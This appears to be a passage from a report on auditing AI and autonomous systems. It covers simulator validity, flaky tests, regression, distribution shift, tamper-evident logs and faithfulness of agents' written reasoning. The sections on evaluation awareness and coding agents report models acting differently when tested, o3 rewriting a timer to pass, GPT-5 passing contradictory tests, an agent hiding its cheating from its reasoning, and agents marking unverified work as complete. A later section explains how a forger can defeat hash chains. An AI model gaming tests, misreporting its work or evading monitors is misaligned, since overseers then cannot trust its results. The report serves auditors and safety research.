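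Comparing simulators with each other is easier than building a track, and it allows many more tests. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 scenarios in both a fast, simplified simulator and a slower, more detailed one. The verdicts matched in 78.5% of scenarios for the driving program Autoware Mini and 62.3% for another, FrenetiX. But both simulators reported a failure for the same scenario in only 1.7% of all cases, so nearly all the matching verdicts were passes. Most disagreements were failures that only the detailed simulator reported.

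They then trained a classifier to predict when the fast and detailed simulators would agree, and used the fast one only for scenarios where it predicted agreement. When they reran a sample of the scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator, 20% of the emergency-braking scenarios and 16% of the FrenetiX scenarios failed in the detailed one. The scenarios came from a search for dangerous situations, so the share of passes that fail on a rerun is probably lower in ordinary driving.

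An agreement rate can thus be high even when the simulator misses most failures. Suppose the restaurant robot's developer runs 100 stopping tests both in simulation and on a real floor. The robot passes both versions of 85 tests and fails both versions of 3. It passes another 10 only in simulation and 2 only on the real floor. The agreement rate is 88%, but the simulator misses 10 of the 13 real failures. Lambertenghi and colleagues want researchers to report all four counts and to separate routine cases from those close to the pass mark. For an auditor, the record should also state the simulator's version and settings, and the conditions under which it was compared with reality.

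Using several simulators helps to avoid false alarms from failures that are peculiar to one of them. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, tested three lane-keeping systems. On average, only 47% of the failures found with a single simulator were confirmed across simulators. The figure rose to 70% when the search itself used several simulators. However, simulators can share the same mistake, so their agreement does not establish what a real car would do.

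### The ISO standard on virtual testing

ISO/PAS 34506, published on 7 October 2026, is the first international standard for judging such simulators. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO issues when the need is urgent and a full International Standard is not ready. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes qualification at three levels: how well the simulation environment performs, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it. Manufacturers can use the results to support applications under the new UN regulation on automated driving, but the regulation's own requirements still apply.

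The scope statement of ISO (2026) excludes the validation of individual simulation models, such as models of sensors or vehicle dynamics, and the evaluation of the driving system's performance. Qualification under the standard would therefore not by itself show that a simulated laser sensor, the weak point in the model-car tests, is accurate enough, or that a car that passed its tests in simulation is safe.

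Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that a simulator trained on recordings may match them and still be wrong once the tested car leaves the recorded path. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a self-driving company that contributed to the standard, told Highways News that he looks forward to it covering the latest simulation methods.

### Tests that change their result when repeated

Software engineers call a test flaky if it can pass on one run and fail on the next although nobody has changed anything. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) found that about a third of the driving scenarios they ran in the widely used simulator CARLA were potentially flaky (*Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments*). *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) attributes this result to unintended randomness in simulators, for example from bugs and the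 software that draws the images.

The problem varies a lot between set-ups. An earlier study by Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, found flakiness in 4% to 68% of tests by one measure and in up to 74% by another. Rerunning the tests also changed how many failures automated test generators appeared to find. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, report these figures and describe three systems whose results vary for different reasons:

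- A lift controller assigns lifts with a randomised search, although its simulator is deterministic.
- A small rover receives its commands slightly earlier or later in each run because computing times and communication delays vary.
- A robot arm's learned policy turns random noise into movements, so the same scene and instruction can produce different actions.

Why the results vary matters for an audit. If the variation comes only from the simulator, it obscures the result, and the developer should try to remove it. The robot arm's randomness is part of the product, so although fixing the random seed would make its tests repeatable, a single repeatable pass would not show how often the arm fails in use.

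Suppose a stopping test fails in 20% of runs. If the developer reruns every failed test once and keeps the better result, the probability of a recorded pass rises from 80% to 96%. The verification record should therefore include every run, with its seed, timing and verdict. Valle and colleagues also found that cutting a failed test down to the events that matter often made the failure recur more reliably, which gives an auditor a better test to rerun.

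### Moving the model to the onboard computer

Developers often train a network on powerful servers and then convert it to run on a smaller computer in the robot. A common step is quantisation, which stores the parameters with fewer digits. For example, suppose the conversion rounds the last constant in the small braking network from 1.1 to 1.0:

$$v=\max(0,\ 19h_1-19h_2+h_3-1.0)$$

With a person 2.0 metres away, the speed is now $9.5-7.6-1.0=0.9$ metres per second, above the robot's limit of 0.8. At 0.45 metres, $h_3$ is 1.05, so the robot moves towards the person at 0.05 metres per second, whereas the original network stopped it. Rerunning the three original tests on the converted network would reveal the excessive speed but not the failure at 0.45 metres. The earlier proof covered that distance, but only for the original network.

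Average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta et al., 2024) compares language models before and after compression. Even when overall accuracy was almost the same, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

The deployed system's timing can also differ from the tested system's, even when every output is the same. At 0.8 metres per second, the restaurant robot moves eight centimetres closer to the person during each tenth of a second of delay. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) treats computing, scheduling and delay as a separate source of the reality gap. One sign of a gap is a "performance flip", in which systems rank differently in simulation than on a real track. The paper recommends that developers report the hardware, how often the control loop runs and a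 histogram of the delays.

Tests with a real vehicle do not always cover the onboard computer. In the model-car experiments, both driving systems ran on a workstation that sent commands to the car over Wi-Fi. This made the comparisons fair, but the results would not show whether the same networks could run fast enough on board.

The record should identify the converted model file, the conversion software and the hardware, and include results from the actual device. It should also state how the policy chooses its actions, because tests may use the highest-scoring action while the deployed system draws one at random.

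### Retraining, new prompts and new tools

Regression testing means rerunning earlier tests after a change to check that what used to work still does. For hand-written software, traceability can help developers limit which tests they rerun. If they change only the code that plays a sound on arrival, they may be able to show that the braking code does not depend on it. Retraining can change a network's output for any input, so developers can rarely make this argument for a retrained network.

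Suppose a robot's old network passes 180 of 200 tests and the retrained one passes 188. The new network passes 13 of the 20 tests that the old one failed, but fails 5 that the old one passed. The pass rate has risen by four percentage points, but if all five new failures involve children, the developer has good reason not to release the update. Yan and colleagues call these new failures negative flips in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021), which proposes a training method that makes them rarer.

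To find negative flips, an auditor needs the result of each test for both versions, not just the two pass rates. If some tests are flaky, the auditor also needs repeated runs, because these tests can change from pass to fail by chance.

A software agent's behaviour can change without retraining. If a developer tests an agent with a tool that only reads a customer database and later adds one that deletes entries, the agent can delete entries by mistake, which was impossible in every earlier test. A new prompt can change how the agent uses all its tools. The test record therefore needs to include the model version, the exact prompt, and the list of tools and their permissions.

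The model's provider may also update it under the same product name. In July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. They had tested only primes. When Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan tried numbers that were not prime, the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime". Neither version could do the task, so the test suite had detected a real change in behaviour that only looked like a lost ability.

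Research on how long test evidence remains valid is still sparse. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorted 262 papers on validating AI agents by their main concern, which was behaviour in 105 papers and validity over time in only 14. Some claims may be unaffected by a change to the system, so discarding all the evidence after every change would be wasteful. But a developer who keeps old results for a new version should record why the change does not invalidate them.

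### The same system in new conditions

Even an unchanged system can become less reliable when its surroundings change. Distribution shift means that the situations in use, or the correct responses to them, occur with different probabilities from those in the training or test data:

$$P_{\text{test}}(x,y)\neq P_{\text{use}}(x,y)$$

Suppose a restaurant robot fails to stop for 0.1% of standing people and 10% of wheelchair users. If wheelchair users make up 1% of the tests, the overall failure rate is about 0.2%. In a restaurant beside a rehabilitation clinic, where wheelchair users make up 20% of the people the robot meets, the rate is about 2.1%. The robot has not changed, but the bound on its failure rate from the original random tests does not apply in the new restaurant.

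The model-car experiments included a change of this kind. The end-to-end network had learned from 50 laps in one laboratory. It then failed all three real runs in a second room, which had a different floor colour, narrower lane markings and a more cluttered background, completing 37% of the course on average. The modular system, which detected obstacles by laser, completed all three runs. A simulation of the second room had predicted that the end-to-end network would succeed, so a distribution shift and a poor simulator can occur together.

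Choosing the model with the best test score may not prepare a system for new conditions. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, explained why. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out test data but behave differently under other conditions.

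D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. Their ordinary test scores were almost identical, but their accuracy varied much more on altered images, such as pixelated ones. Networks trained to detect diabetic eye disease showed the same pattern when the photographs came from a type of camera missing from the training data.

Copies of a model that score almost the same on a standard test can differ widely on a variation of it. McCoy, Min and Linzen, in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), trained 100 copies of a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. Their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on a simple variation, where they had to recognise that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor".

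Later studies disagree about how well an ordinary test score predicts performance on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller and colleagues found that across many image datasets, models with better ordinary scores usually also did better on shifted data, though there were exceptions. Teney and colleagues replied in 2022 that on real datasets, models with better ordinary scores can do worse on shifted data, and that researchers miss this if they examine only the models with the best ordinary scores. A good score therefore gives an auditor some evidence of performance in new conditions, but not enough to choose between two models that score almost the same.

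An auditor can look for underspecification if the developer trains several copies with different seeds and records how each one performs under changed lighting, with other sensors or in a new building. If the copies disagree, their shared test score is a poor guide to how any one of them will perform in those conditions, but even if they agree, they may all be wrong. The developer also needs to record the test conditions so that someone can compare them with data from actual use.

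### The car that recognised its emissions test

Changes in lighting or furniture are accidental, but a manufacturer can also design a product to behave differently during a test. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of doing this with its diesel cars. Official emissions tests took place on rollers in a laboratory and followed a published speed schedule. The cars' software detected tests from signals such as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. It turned the emission controls fully on during tests and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

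The laboratory records were genuine and covered the right cars and the right requirement. The cars would have passed the official test again if it had been repeated. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. To expose this kind of discrepancy, the record must include tests that the system cannot easily distinguish from normal use.

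### Language models that recognise evaluations

A language model can detect signs of a test without being programmed to. Test scenarios often have invented company names, oddly convenient evidence or the format of a known benchmark. Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness".

Researchers can measure how well a model distinguishes tests from real use by showing it transcripts of conversations and asking how likely each is to come from a test. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports their results as an AUROC, the probability that the model gives a random test transcript a higher score than a random transcript from real use. Guessing gives 0.5. The best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. *EvalDetectBench* also found that the scores depend on how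 researchers word the question and on which model wrote the transcript, so the exact figures need some caution.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activations of six models, with an AUROC above 0.7 for each model. The activations therefore differ between the two kinds of prompt, but the result does not show that this difference affects the model's behaviour.

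How often a model mentions being tested without a prompt is a poor guide to how often it can identify a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports a UK AI Security Institute comparison of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor Opus 4.6. The share of tests that the models identified when asked after the interaction rose from 12.5% to 45.5%, while the share in which they mentioned being tested without a prompt fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An auditor who searched the transcripts for such remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

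### When recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test distorts the evidence only if it changes how the model behaves. The size of the error can vary widely, depending on which tests the model recognises. Suppose a model recognises a random 45.5% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. If its true failure rate is 1%, the tests will show a rate of about 0.55%. But if it recognises exactly the tests it would otherwise fail, they will show no failures.

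Models that mention being tested often behave more safely, but this correlation is hard to interpret because a scenario that is obviously a test may also be obviously about safety. Experiments that change only the model's belief about being tested are more informative. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research, OpenAI and elsewhere, trained two OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly withholding relevant information. In the larger model, o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. Adding or removing written reasoning about being tested changed the rate. Recognising a test therefore had some effect on behaviour, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

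Anthropic ran a similar check on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, after the model wrote in some safety tests that it thought it was being tested. Researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests and reran the scenarios. Harmful behaviour became more common in some of them, but Anthropic concluded that much of the model's improvement over its predecessors was real. It also said its test scenarios needed to be more realistic. OpenAI has tried building tests from past ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, so that the inputs resemble ordinary use.

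Realistic inputs make tests harder for a system to recognise, and suppressing its internal signs of recognition helps estimate how much recognition matters. But realism is hard to achieve for rare and dangerous situations, because there may be no real conversations to copy, and suppression may miss some internal signs or disturb unrelated behaviour. A useful record would include results for the same tasks with and without cues that reveal a test, and explain how recognition was measured.

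### Coding agents that pass without doing the task

An agent can also pass a test without doing what the developer wanted, whether or not it behaves differently in real use. Coding agents have many opportunities for this because they can often read the tests and edit files. If a test expects the answer 42, the agent can write a program that always returns 42.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 runs (about 30%) on a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on a broader set of software tasks. METR suggested that the rate was higher on the research tasks because the agent could see the whole scoring program. In one task, the agent had to make a program faster and instead altered the timer that measured its speed. A pass rate can depend heavily on what the agent can see and change during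 the test.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures this behaviour more directly. Its coding tasks have tests that were altered to contradict the written instructions. An agent that follows the instructions must fail, so every pass is a sign of cheating. On one set of these tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. This does not mean that GPT-5 cheats in 76% of ordinary tasks, most of which have an honest solution. Hiding the tests from the agents reduced cheating to almost nothing.

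A system can pass tests without cheating and still do inadequate work. In a 2026 study, METR asked maintainers of open-source software to review code changes that AI agents had written and that had passed a popular benchmark's automated tests. METR estimated that the maintainers would reject about half of the changes, after adjusting for the fact that they also reject some good human work. Some changes were badly written, and others broke something that the tests didn't check.

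Developers have reduced cheating by models. Anthropic said in May 2025 that its Claude 4 models were 65% less likely than Claude Sonnet 3.7 to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks especially prone to this behaviour. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that a second model could often catch cheating by reading an agent's written reasoning. However, when OpenAI trained an agent to avoid reasoning that looked like cheating, the agent still cheated but often stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

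The most useful safeguards for an audit are ordinary ones. The developer can keep the final tests where the agent cannot read or change them, save the complete code change with the verdict, and have someone review a random sample of the passes. The record should state which files and tools the agent could reach during the test, because a pass is much weaker evidence if the agent could edit the test.

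## Whether a log describes a learned policy

Once a system is in use, the main evidence of what it did is its run log, which records the observations, actions and results of each run. Event data recorders in cars keep a brief log of this kind around a crash. An auditor needs to know whether anyone has altered the log. Even an unaltered log covers only the situations that arose, so the auditor also needs to know how much it reveals about the policy that chose the actions.

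### Three entries in a chain

A hash function turns any text into a short code. With a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, changing a single character gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. In a hash chain, the logger computes each entry's code from the entry itself and the code of the entry before it:

$$h_t = H(h_{t-1}\,\|\,e_t)$$

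Here $e_t$ is the content of entry $t$, $h_t$ is its code, $H$ is the hash function, and $\|$ joins the two texts.

Suppose the restaurant robot drives towards a dummy in a simulator and logs an entry every half second. Real codes are much longer than the made-up ones here.

| Entry | Distance before | Speed | Distance after | Previous code | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 m | 0.8 m/s | 1.2 m | 000 | 4f1 |
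| 2 | 1.2 m | 0.8 m/s | 0.8 m | 4f1 | b82 |
| 3 | 0.8 m | 0 m/s | 0.8 m | b82 | 07c |

Entry 2 breaks the 1.5-metre stopping rule. If someone tries to hide this by changing the speed in entry 2 to zero, the entry no longer produces the code b82, and an auditor who recomputes the codes will notice. The auditor will also notice if someone deletes entry 2, because entry 3 still contains b82.

But a forger who controls the whole file can recompute the codes of entries 2 and 3, which makes the chain consistent again. The forger can also delete entry 3, which leaves a shorter but valid chain. To detect these changes, the auditor needs an earlier copy of the final code, or entries signed with a key that the forger doesn't have. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks the protection of records in four levels: none, append-only (nobody can delete or reorder entries), hash-chained,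 and digitally signed.

### Replaying the run

In a replay, the auditor starts the simulator from the recorded seed, gives it the recorded actions and compares the results with the recorded ones. This exposes the forged entry 2 even after the forger has recomputed the codes, because a robot that stands still 1.2 metres from a dummy cannot be 0.8 metres away half a second later.

A more thorough forger would also change the later distances so that the robot appears to stay stopped at 1.2 metres. This invented run obeys the simulator's physics and passes the replay. The auditor can still catch it by giving the recorded observation to the saved network. If the network outputs 0.8 metres per second at 1.2 metres, the network did not produce the logged action. This check works only if the auditor has the right model file and the policy's choices are reproducible. For a log from a real restaurant,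 the auditor can't use replay at all, because nobody can rerun the evening.

These checks also don't reveal what the logger left out or got wrong. If the logger crashes whenever the robot bumps into someone and resumes a minute later, the surviving entries still form a valid chain. If a mirrored tray causes a false distance reading, the log contains that reading, and the network's action matches it. Signatures have the same limit. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes that software agents should collect signed evidence before high-risk actions, but acknowledges that a signature shows who vouched for a fact without showing that the fact is true.

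False entries can also arise without bad intent. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, analysed 45 real sessions of coding agents from one developer's computer. Of 3,548 requests to edit a file, 40 never succeeded. A logger that recorded each edit when the agent requested it would have listed 40 edits that never happened, about one in 90, and a hash chain would have preserved those false entries. Their logger therefore records the request and its outcome separately.

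Chaining takes little compute. Their log of 42,398 events took a third of a second to verify on a laptop. It was a fifth of the size of the raw transcripts, partly because it leaves out the text of prompts, commands and files. Leaving out the text is reasonable, since 1,326 of the raw records contained what looked like passwords or access keys, but an auditor can then see from the log only that an edit took place, not what the agent wrote.

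### Liu's six properties

A log can pass all these checks and still describe the policy poorly. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu tested this in September 2026 on two small standard control tasks. In CartPole, a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright and earns a point per step, up to 500. In Acrobot, a two-part arm has to swing its tip above a line and loses a point per step until it succeeds, with a worst possible score of −500. For each task, Liu trained eight networks that differed only in their random seeds.

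To turn the logs into readable rules, Liu divided each number in the observation into four bins. CartPole has four such numbers, which gives $4^4 = 256$ cells, and Acrobot has six, which gives 4,096. All eight networks share the same bins, so their rules can be compared. For each cell, the software counts the actions in the training log. The most common action becomes a rule if it occurs at least eight times and makes up at least 70% of the actions in that cell. If the cart was in a cell 40 times and moved left 30 times, the rule is "move left", with a confidence of 75%.

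Liu then checked six properties separately:

| Property | What Liu checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trace integrity | Whether the hash chain is valid and replay matches exactly | Passed on both tasks |
| Lossless coding | Whether the compressed log unpacks to the exact original | Passed, but ordinary compression gave smaller files |
| Rule coverage | How often some rule applies in new runs | 98% of steps on CartPole and 96% on Acrobot, with all eight rule sets merged |
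| Behavioural agreement | How often two networks choose the same action in fresh states | 51.4% on CartPole, not measured on Acrobot |
| Composition quality | The score of a policy that merges the eight rule sets | 206 on CartPole, −443 on Acrobot |
| Value-model reliability | Whether estimates of future reward, fitted to the logs, are good enough to choose actions by | Failed: 9 on CartPole, almost −500 on Acrobot |

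Checking integrity was the easy part, and all of the nearly 2.9 million replayed transitions matched exactly. Liu also changed one reward in a copy of a log without recomputing the codes, and the checker rejected the copy at the first step. This test covers only the careless forgery described above, not the thorough one.

High coverage did not mean that the rules were accurate. On average, a single CartPole network's own rules applied to 48% of the steps in new runs and matched the network's action in 89% of those steps. When Liu forced the networks to follow their rules during training, coverage rose to 76% but accuracy fell to 68%. Liu therefore argues that auditors should report the six results side by side and never average them.

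### Similar rules, different behaviour

Liu measured how similar two rule sets are with the Jaccard index, the number of rules they share divided by the number of different rules in the two sets together:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Two sets of 100 rules that share 72 have a Jaccard index of 72/128, or 0.56. The 28 pairs of CartPole networks also averaged 0.56.

Liu directly compared the behaviour of one pair of networks, which had an index of 0.58. Their rules gave the same action in all 77 cells that both rule sets covered. But on 10,000 fresh states, half from new runs of each network, the networks chose the same action 51.4% of the time. CartPole has only two actions, so this is barely above the 50% expected from random choices.

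The two networks seem to have learned to balance the pole in different regions. In 5,000 states that one network visited, it moved left and right about equally often, while the other chose one direction in 4,994 of them. The reverse comparison gave almost the same result. The bins may also be too coarse, since two networks can both mostly move left in a cell and still differ in many of its individual states. Either way, a developer who has tested one trained copy cannot use similar rule sets as evidence that another copy will behave the same.

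### Sampled actions and highest-scoring actions

During training, Liu's networks sampled actions from the probabilities they computed, so that they would explore. In the main tests, each network always took its highest-scoring action. Rules derived from the training log can therefore misdescribe the tested policy even if every count is right.

Suppose a cell contains two kinds of state. In the first, the network gives "left" a probability of 51%, and the log records 51 moves to the left and 49 to the right. In the second, the network moves right on all 80 visits. In total, 129 of the 180 moves (72%) are to the right, so the rule for the cell is "move right". But if the network always took its highest-scoring action, it would move left on every visit to the first kind of state, which is 100 of the 180 visits.

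On Acrobot, this mismatch apparently had a large effect. When the eight networks' rules conflict, the merged policy follows the rule with the highest confidence. With rules from sampled actions, it scored −443, far worse than picking among the conflicting rules at random (−187). After Liu rebuilt the rules from the networks' highest-scoring actions, the merged policy scored −142 and random picking scored −234. On CartPole, the rebuilt rules scored slightly worse than the old ones (191 against 206).

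These scores are only indirect evidence of how well the rules describe the networks. Each of the eight Acrobot networks scored −500 on its own when it took its top-ranked actions, so a merged policy that scores −142 behaves unlike any of them. An auditor would want to compare each rule set's choices with those of its own network, using the same method of choosing the network's actions as in deployment.

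The study covers two small tasks, one way of dividing the states and one hardware and software configuration, and the 51.4% comes from a single pair of networks. The figures may be quite different for a robot with cameras. But one counterexample is enough to show that similar rules do not guarantee similar behaviour.

### A readable copy of the network

Another way to get readable rules is to train a simpler model to imitate the network. A well-known method is VIPER, which Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama published in 2018. It produces a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. VIPER lets the tree act, looks up what the network would have done in the states that the tree reached, and adds those states and actions to the tree's training examples. It gives more weight to states in which a wrong action would have worse consequences. Solvers can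 verify such trees much more easily than networks, and Liu notes that VIPER was published with formal verification results on several control tasks.

The proof is about the tree, however. Suppose a tree that imitates the small braking network has a single question: is the person less than 1.5 metres away? If so, the speed is zero, and otherwise it is 0.8 metres per second. It takes one line to prove that this tree stops for a person at 0.2 metres. The network drives into that person, although it agrees with the tree on 95% of the distances from 0 to 10 metres. (They differ below 0.4 metres, and between 1.5 and 1.6 metres, where the network is slower.)

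If the tree performs well enough, the developer can deploy it instead of the network, and the proof covers the deployed system. Otherwise, the proof applies to the network only where the two agree. Testing can estimate how often they agree, but proving that they agree across a whole range of inputs requires verifying the network itself.

### What an auditor needs from an agent's log

Software agents raise further problems, because their actions include database queries, messages and tasks they hand to other agents. Nian and colleagues set out five dimensions of auditability for such agents. In their example, a company's agent reads customer records and sends an email that turns out to disclose information it shouldn't.

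| Dimension | Auditor's question | Example of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log lists a database call but not the query or the data it returned |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits that a check blocked a first email and the agent retried with new wording |
| Policy checkability | Can anyone decide whether the agent complied? | The log has no field for human approval |
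| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names the agent that made the call but not the one that delegated the task |
| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | An administrator can edit the entries without leaving a trace |

Recording more events does not help if the log lacks a field that a rule depends on. If a rule requires approval and the log has no approval field, an auditor cannot decide whether the agent obeyed the rule. Nian and colleagues treat "undecidable" as a third verdict beside "complied" and "violated". They also point out a problem that their coverage measure does not solve. If the log shows no approval step, the step may not have happened or the logger may have missed it. Markers at the start and end of each phase would help distinguish these cases.

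An agent's own progress reports are also weak evidence. In the coding sessions, Khan and K S counted 322 to-do items that agents had marked as completed after editing files. For 186 of them (57.8%), their software found no test or other check between the last edit and the completion mark. The log is good evidence that the agent marked the item as completed, but not that the work was finished or correct.

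### What an ordinary admission log leaves out

Many computer systems already have admission control, a checker that receives one proposed change, admits or rejects it, and writes a log entry. Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, compared such a log with a fuller "decision artifact", which also stores the alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them. The comparison used ten decisions based on published rules for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many computers. Chernov posed six questions that an auditor might ask:

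1. Was the request admitted?
2. Which option served it?
3. What else did the system consider?
4. Why did it reject each rejected alternative?
5. Was a compliant alternative available?
6. Can the auditor derive the decision again from the record and check it?

The admission log was enough to answer the first and fourth questions, and the decision artifact was enough to answer all six. This result depends heavily on the questions, which Chernov chose, and several of them concern alternatives that an admission checker never receives. The sixth question is the most useful for an audit. In all ten cases, the system chose the option that, according to the record, ranked highest among those that passed the rules. This confirms that the record is consistent with the decision, but the check relies on the recorded rule results, so it would not reveal a rule that the system applied wrongly.

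In Chernov's system, a written rule eliminates each rejected option, so the log can record the reason for the rejection. When a language model picks the action, there is usually no such rule, and the closest thing to a reason in the log is the text the model writes before it acts.

### Written reasoning as a record of text

A stored copy of an agent's reasoning is good evidence that the model produced that text, but experiments so far have had mixed results on whether such text causes the agent's actions.

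Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid to fetch a key and open a door. They cut off its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. In the median case, the preferred move stopped changing 49% of the way through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the text contained an explicit commitment to a move, and in all but one of them the preference had settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens (word fragments). An auditor who reads the agent's stated decision is therefore usually reading text written after the choice had settled. But when Okcu and colleagues inserted reasoning from a different decision, the forced move followed the inserted text, so the text still affected the choice.

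Changing a single statement can have much less effect. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), small Qwen models had to handle locked and unlocked files differently. Editing a file's stated status in the finished reasoning changed whether the agent moved the file in only one pair of cases. In one example, the edited text listed a file as unlocked but still contained the old conclusion not to touch it, and the agent left the file alone. The action may have depended on the conclusion rather than on the status that supposedly supported it.

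Asking the agent to explain itself afterwards is less reliable. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. The models almost always included Einstein. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning saying that it must avoid Einstein because it hated humans. Across 50 questions of this kind, the share of lists with the expected item fell from over 99% to between 8% and 26%, depending on the model. When asked why they had left the item out, the models acknowledged the inserted reason in only 1.0% to 17.9% of cases, and usually gave an unrelated, harmless explanation. With milder reasons, they acknowledged it in 14% to 71% of cases. Inserting text is artificial, but the result is a strong reason to save the original reasoning instead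 of relying on a later explanation. That may be impossible with closed models, which Hao and colleagues excluded because their reasoning is not publicly accessible.

The reasoning can also omit a cause. In a common test, researchers put a hint in the prompt and count how often a model that uses the hint mentions it. Young (2026) cites earlier evaluations in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, though both models are now old. Results vary with the task, and work that *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews suggests that written reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. An auditor can therefore trust the reasoning behind a long calculation somewhat more than the reasoning behind an easy choice.

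The model card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well the model's written reasoning can be monitored, compared with earlier models. OpenAI says the evidence that such models could evade monitoring comes largely from tests that instructed them to do so, but concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the reasoning.

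A more direct way to find a cause is to change the input and run the model again. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the errors to 1 in 30 attempts, so the names were at least part of the cause. The paper also reports that three tools for reading a model's internal activations did not improve predictions of which edits would change its behaviour, compared with reading the transcript alone.

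An auditor can run this kind of experiment on a deployed agent only if the log contains the prompt, model version, settings and results of earlier tool calls, and the developer keeps that model version available.

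## Checking recorded runs against written rules

If an agent's run logs are authentic and detailed enough, an auditor can use them to check whether the agent followed its written rules, whatever score it received. In *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, Huang (2026) did this for 456 recorded runs of a telecom service agent. Huang applied several checking methods in turn and entered the results in an "assurance ledger", a table showing which requirements the evidence establishes and for which system.

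### The agent and its 20 rules

The runs come from the benchmark in *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025). A language-model agent talks to a simulated customer whose phone has no service, has poor mobile data or cannot send picture messages. The agent can read and change account records, and the customer can change settings on a simulated phone when the agent asks. The agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempted each of the 114 tasks four times. The benchmark's outcome check tests how each run ended, for example whether the phone works again. When the agent cannot solve a problem alone, it should hand the customer over to a person. Of the 456 runs, 231 failed the check.

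The agent also has a written policy and a troubleshooting guide. Huang took 20 rules from them, linked each rule to its source passage and had people audit the set, which led to repairs to two rules. The rules have the form "when this happens, the agent shall do that", as in *Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026). This form makes it possible to check separately whether a rule's condition arose and whether the agent then complied. Otherwise, a rule that never applied would look the same as one the agent always followed. When Tan and colleagues checked benchmark runs against the instruction documents the agents had received, the runs exercised only 39% to 46% of the instructions on average.

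In the telecom runs, every rule applied at least 32 times. Some of the results were:

| Rule | Runs where it applied | Runs that broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer before changing the account | 302 | 0 |
| Sell at most 2 GB of extra data | 181 | 0 |
| Check data usage before selling extra data | 181 | 0 |
| Do not restore a line after a record has shown that its contract ended | 32 | 30 |
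| Confirm that the SIM card works after reseating it | 218 | 118 |
| Do not put text and a tool call in the same message | 456 | 452 |

### The contract rule in symbols

A phone line can be suspended because of an unpaid bill or an ended contract. The policy allows the agent to restore a line once the customer has paid all overdue bills, but not if the contract end date has passed. Huang writes this prohibition in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events:

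$$\mathbf{G}\,\forall \ell\,\big(e(\ell)\Rightarrow \mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\mathrm{Exec}(\mathrm{resume}(\ell))\big)$$

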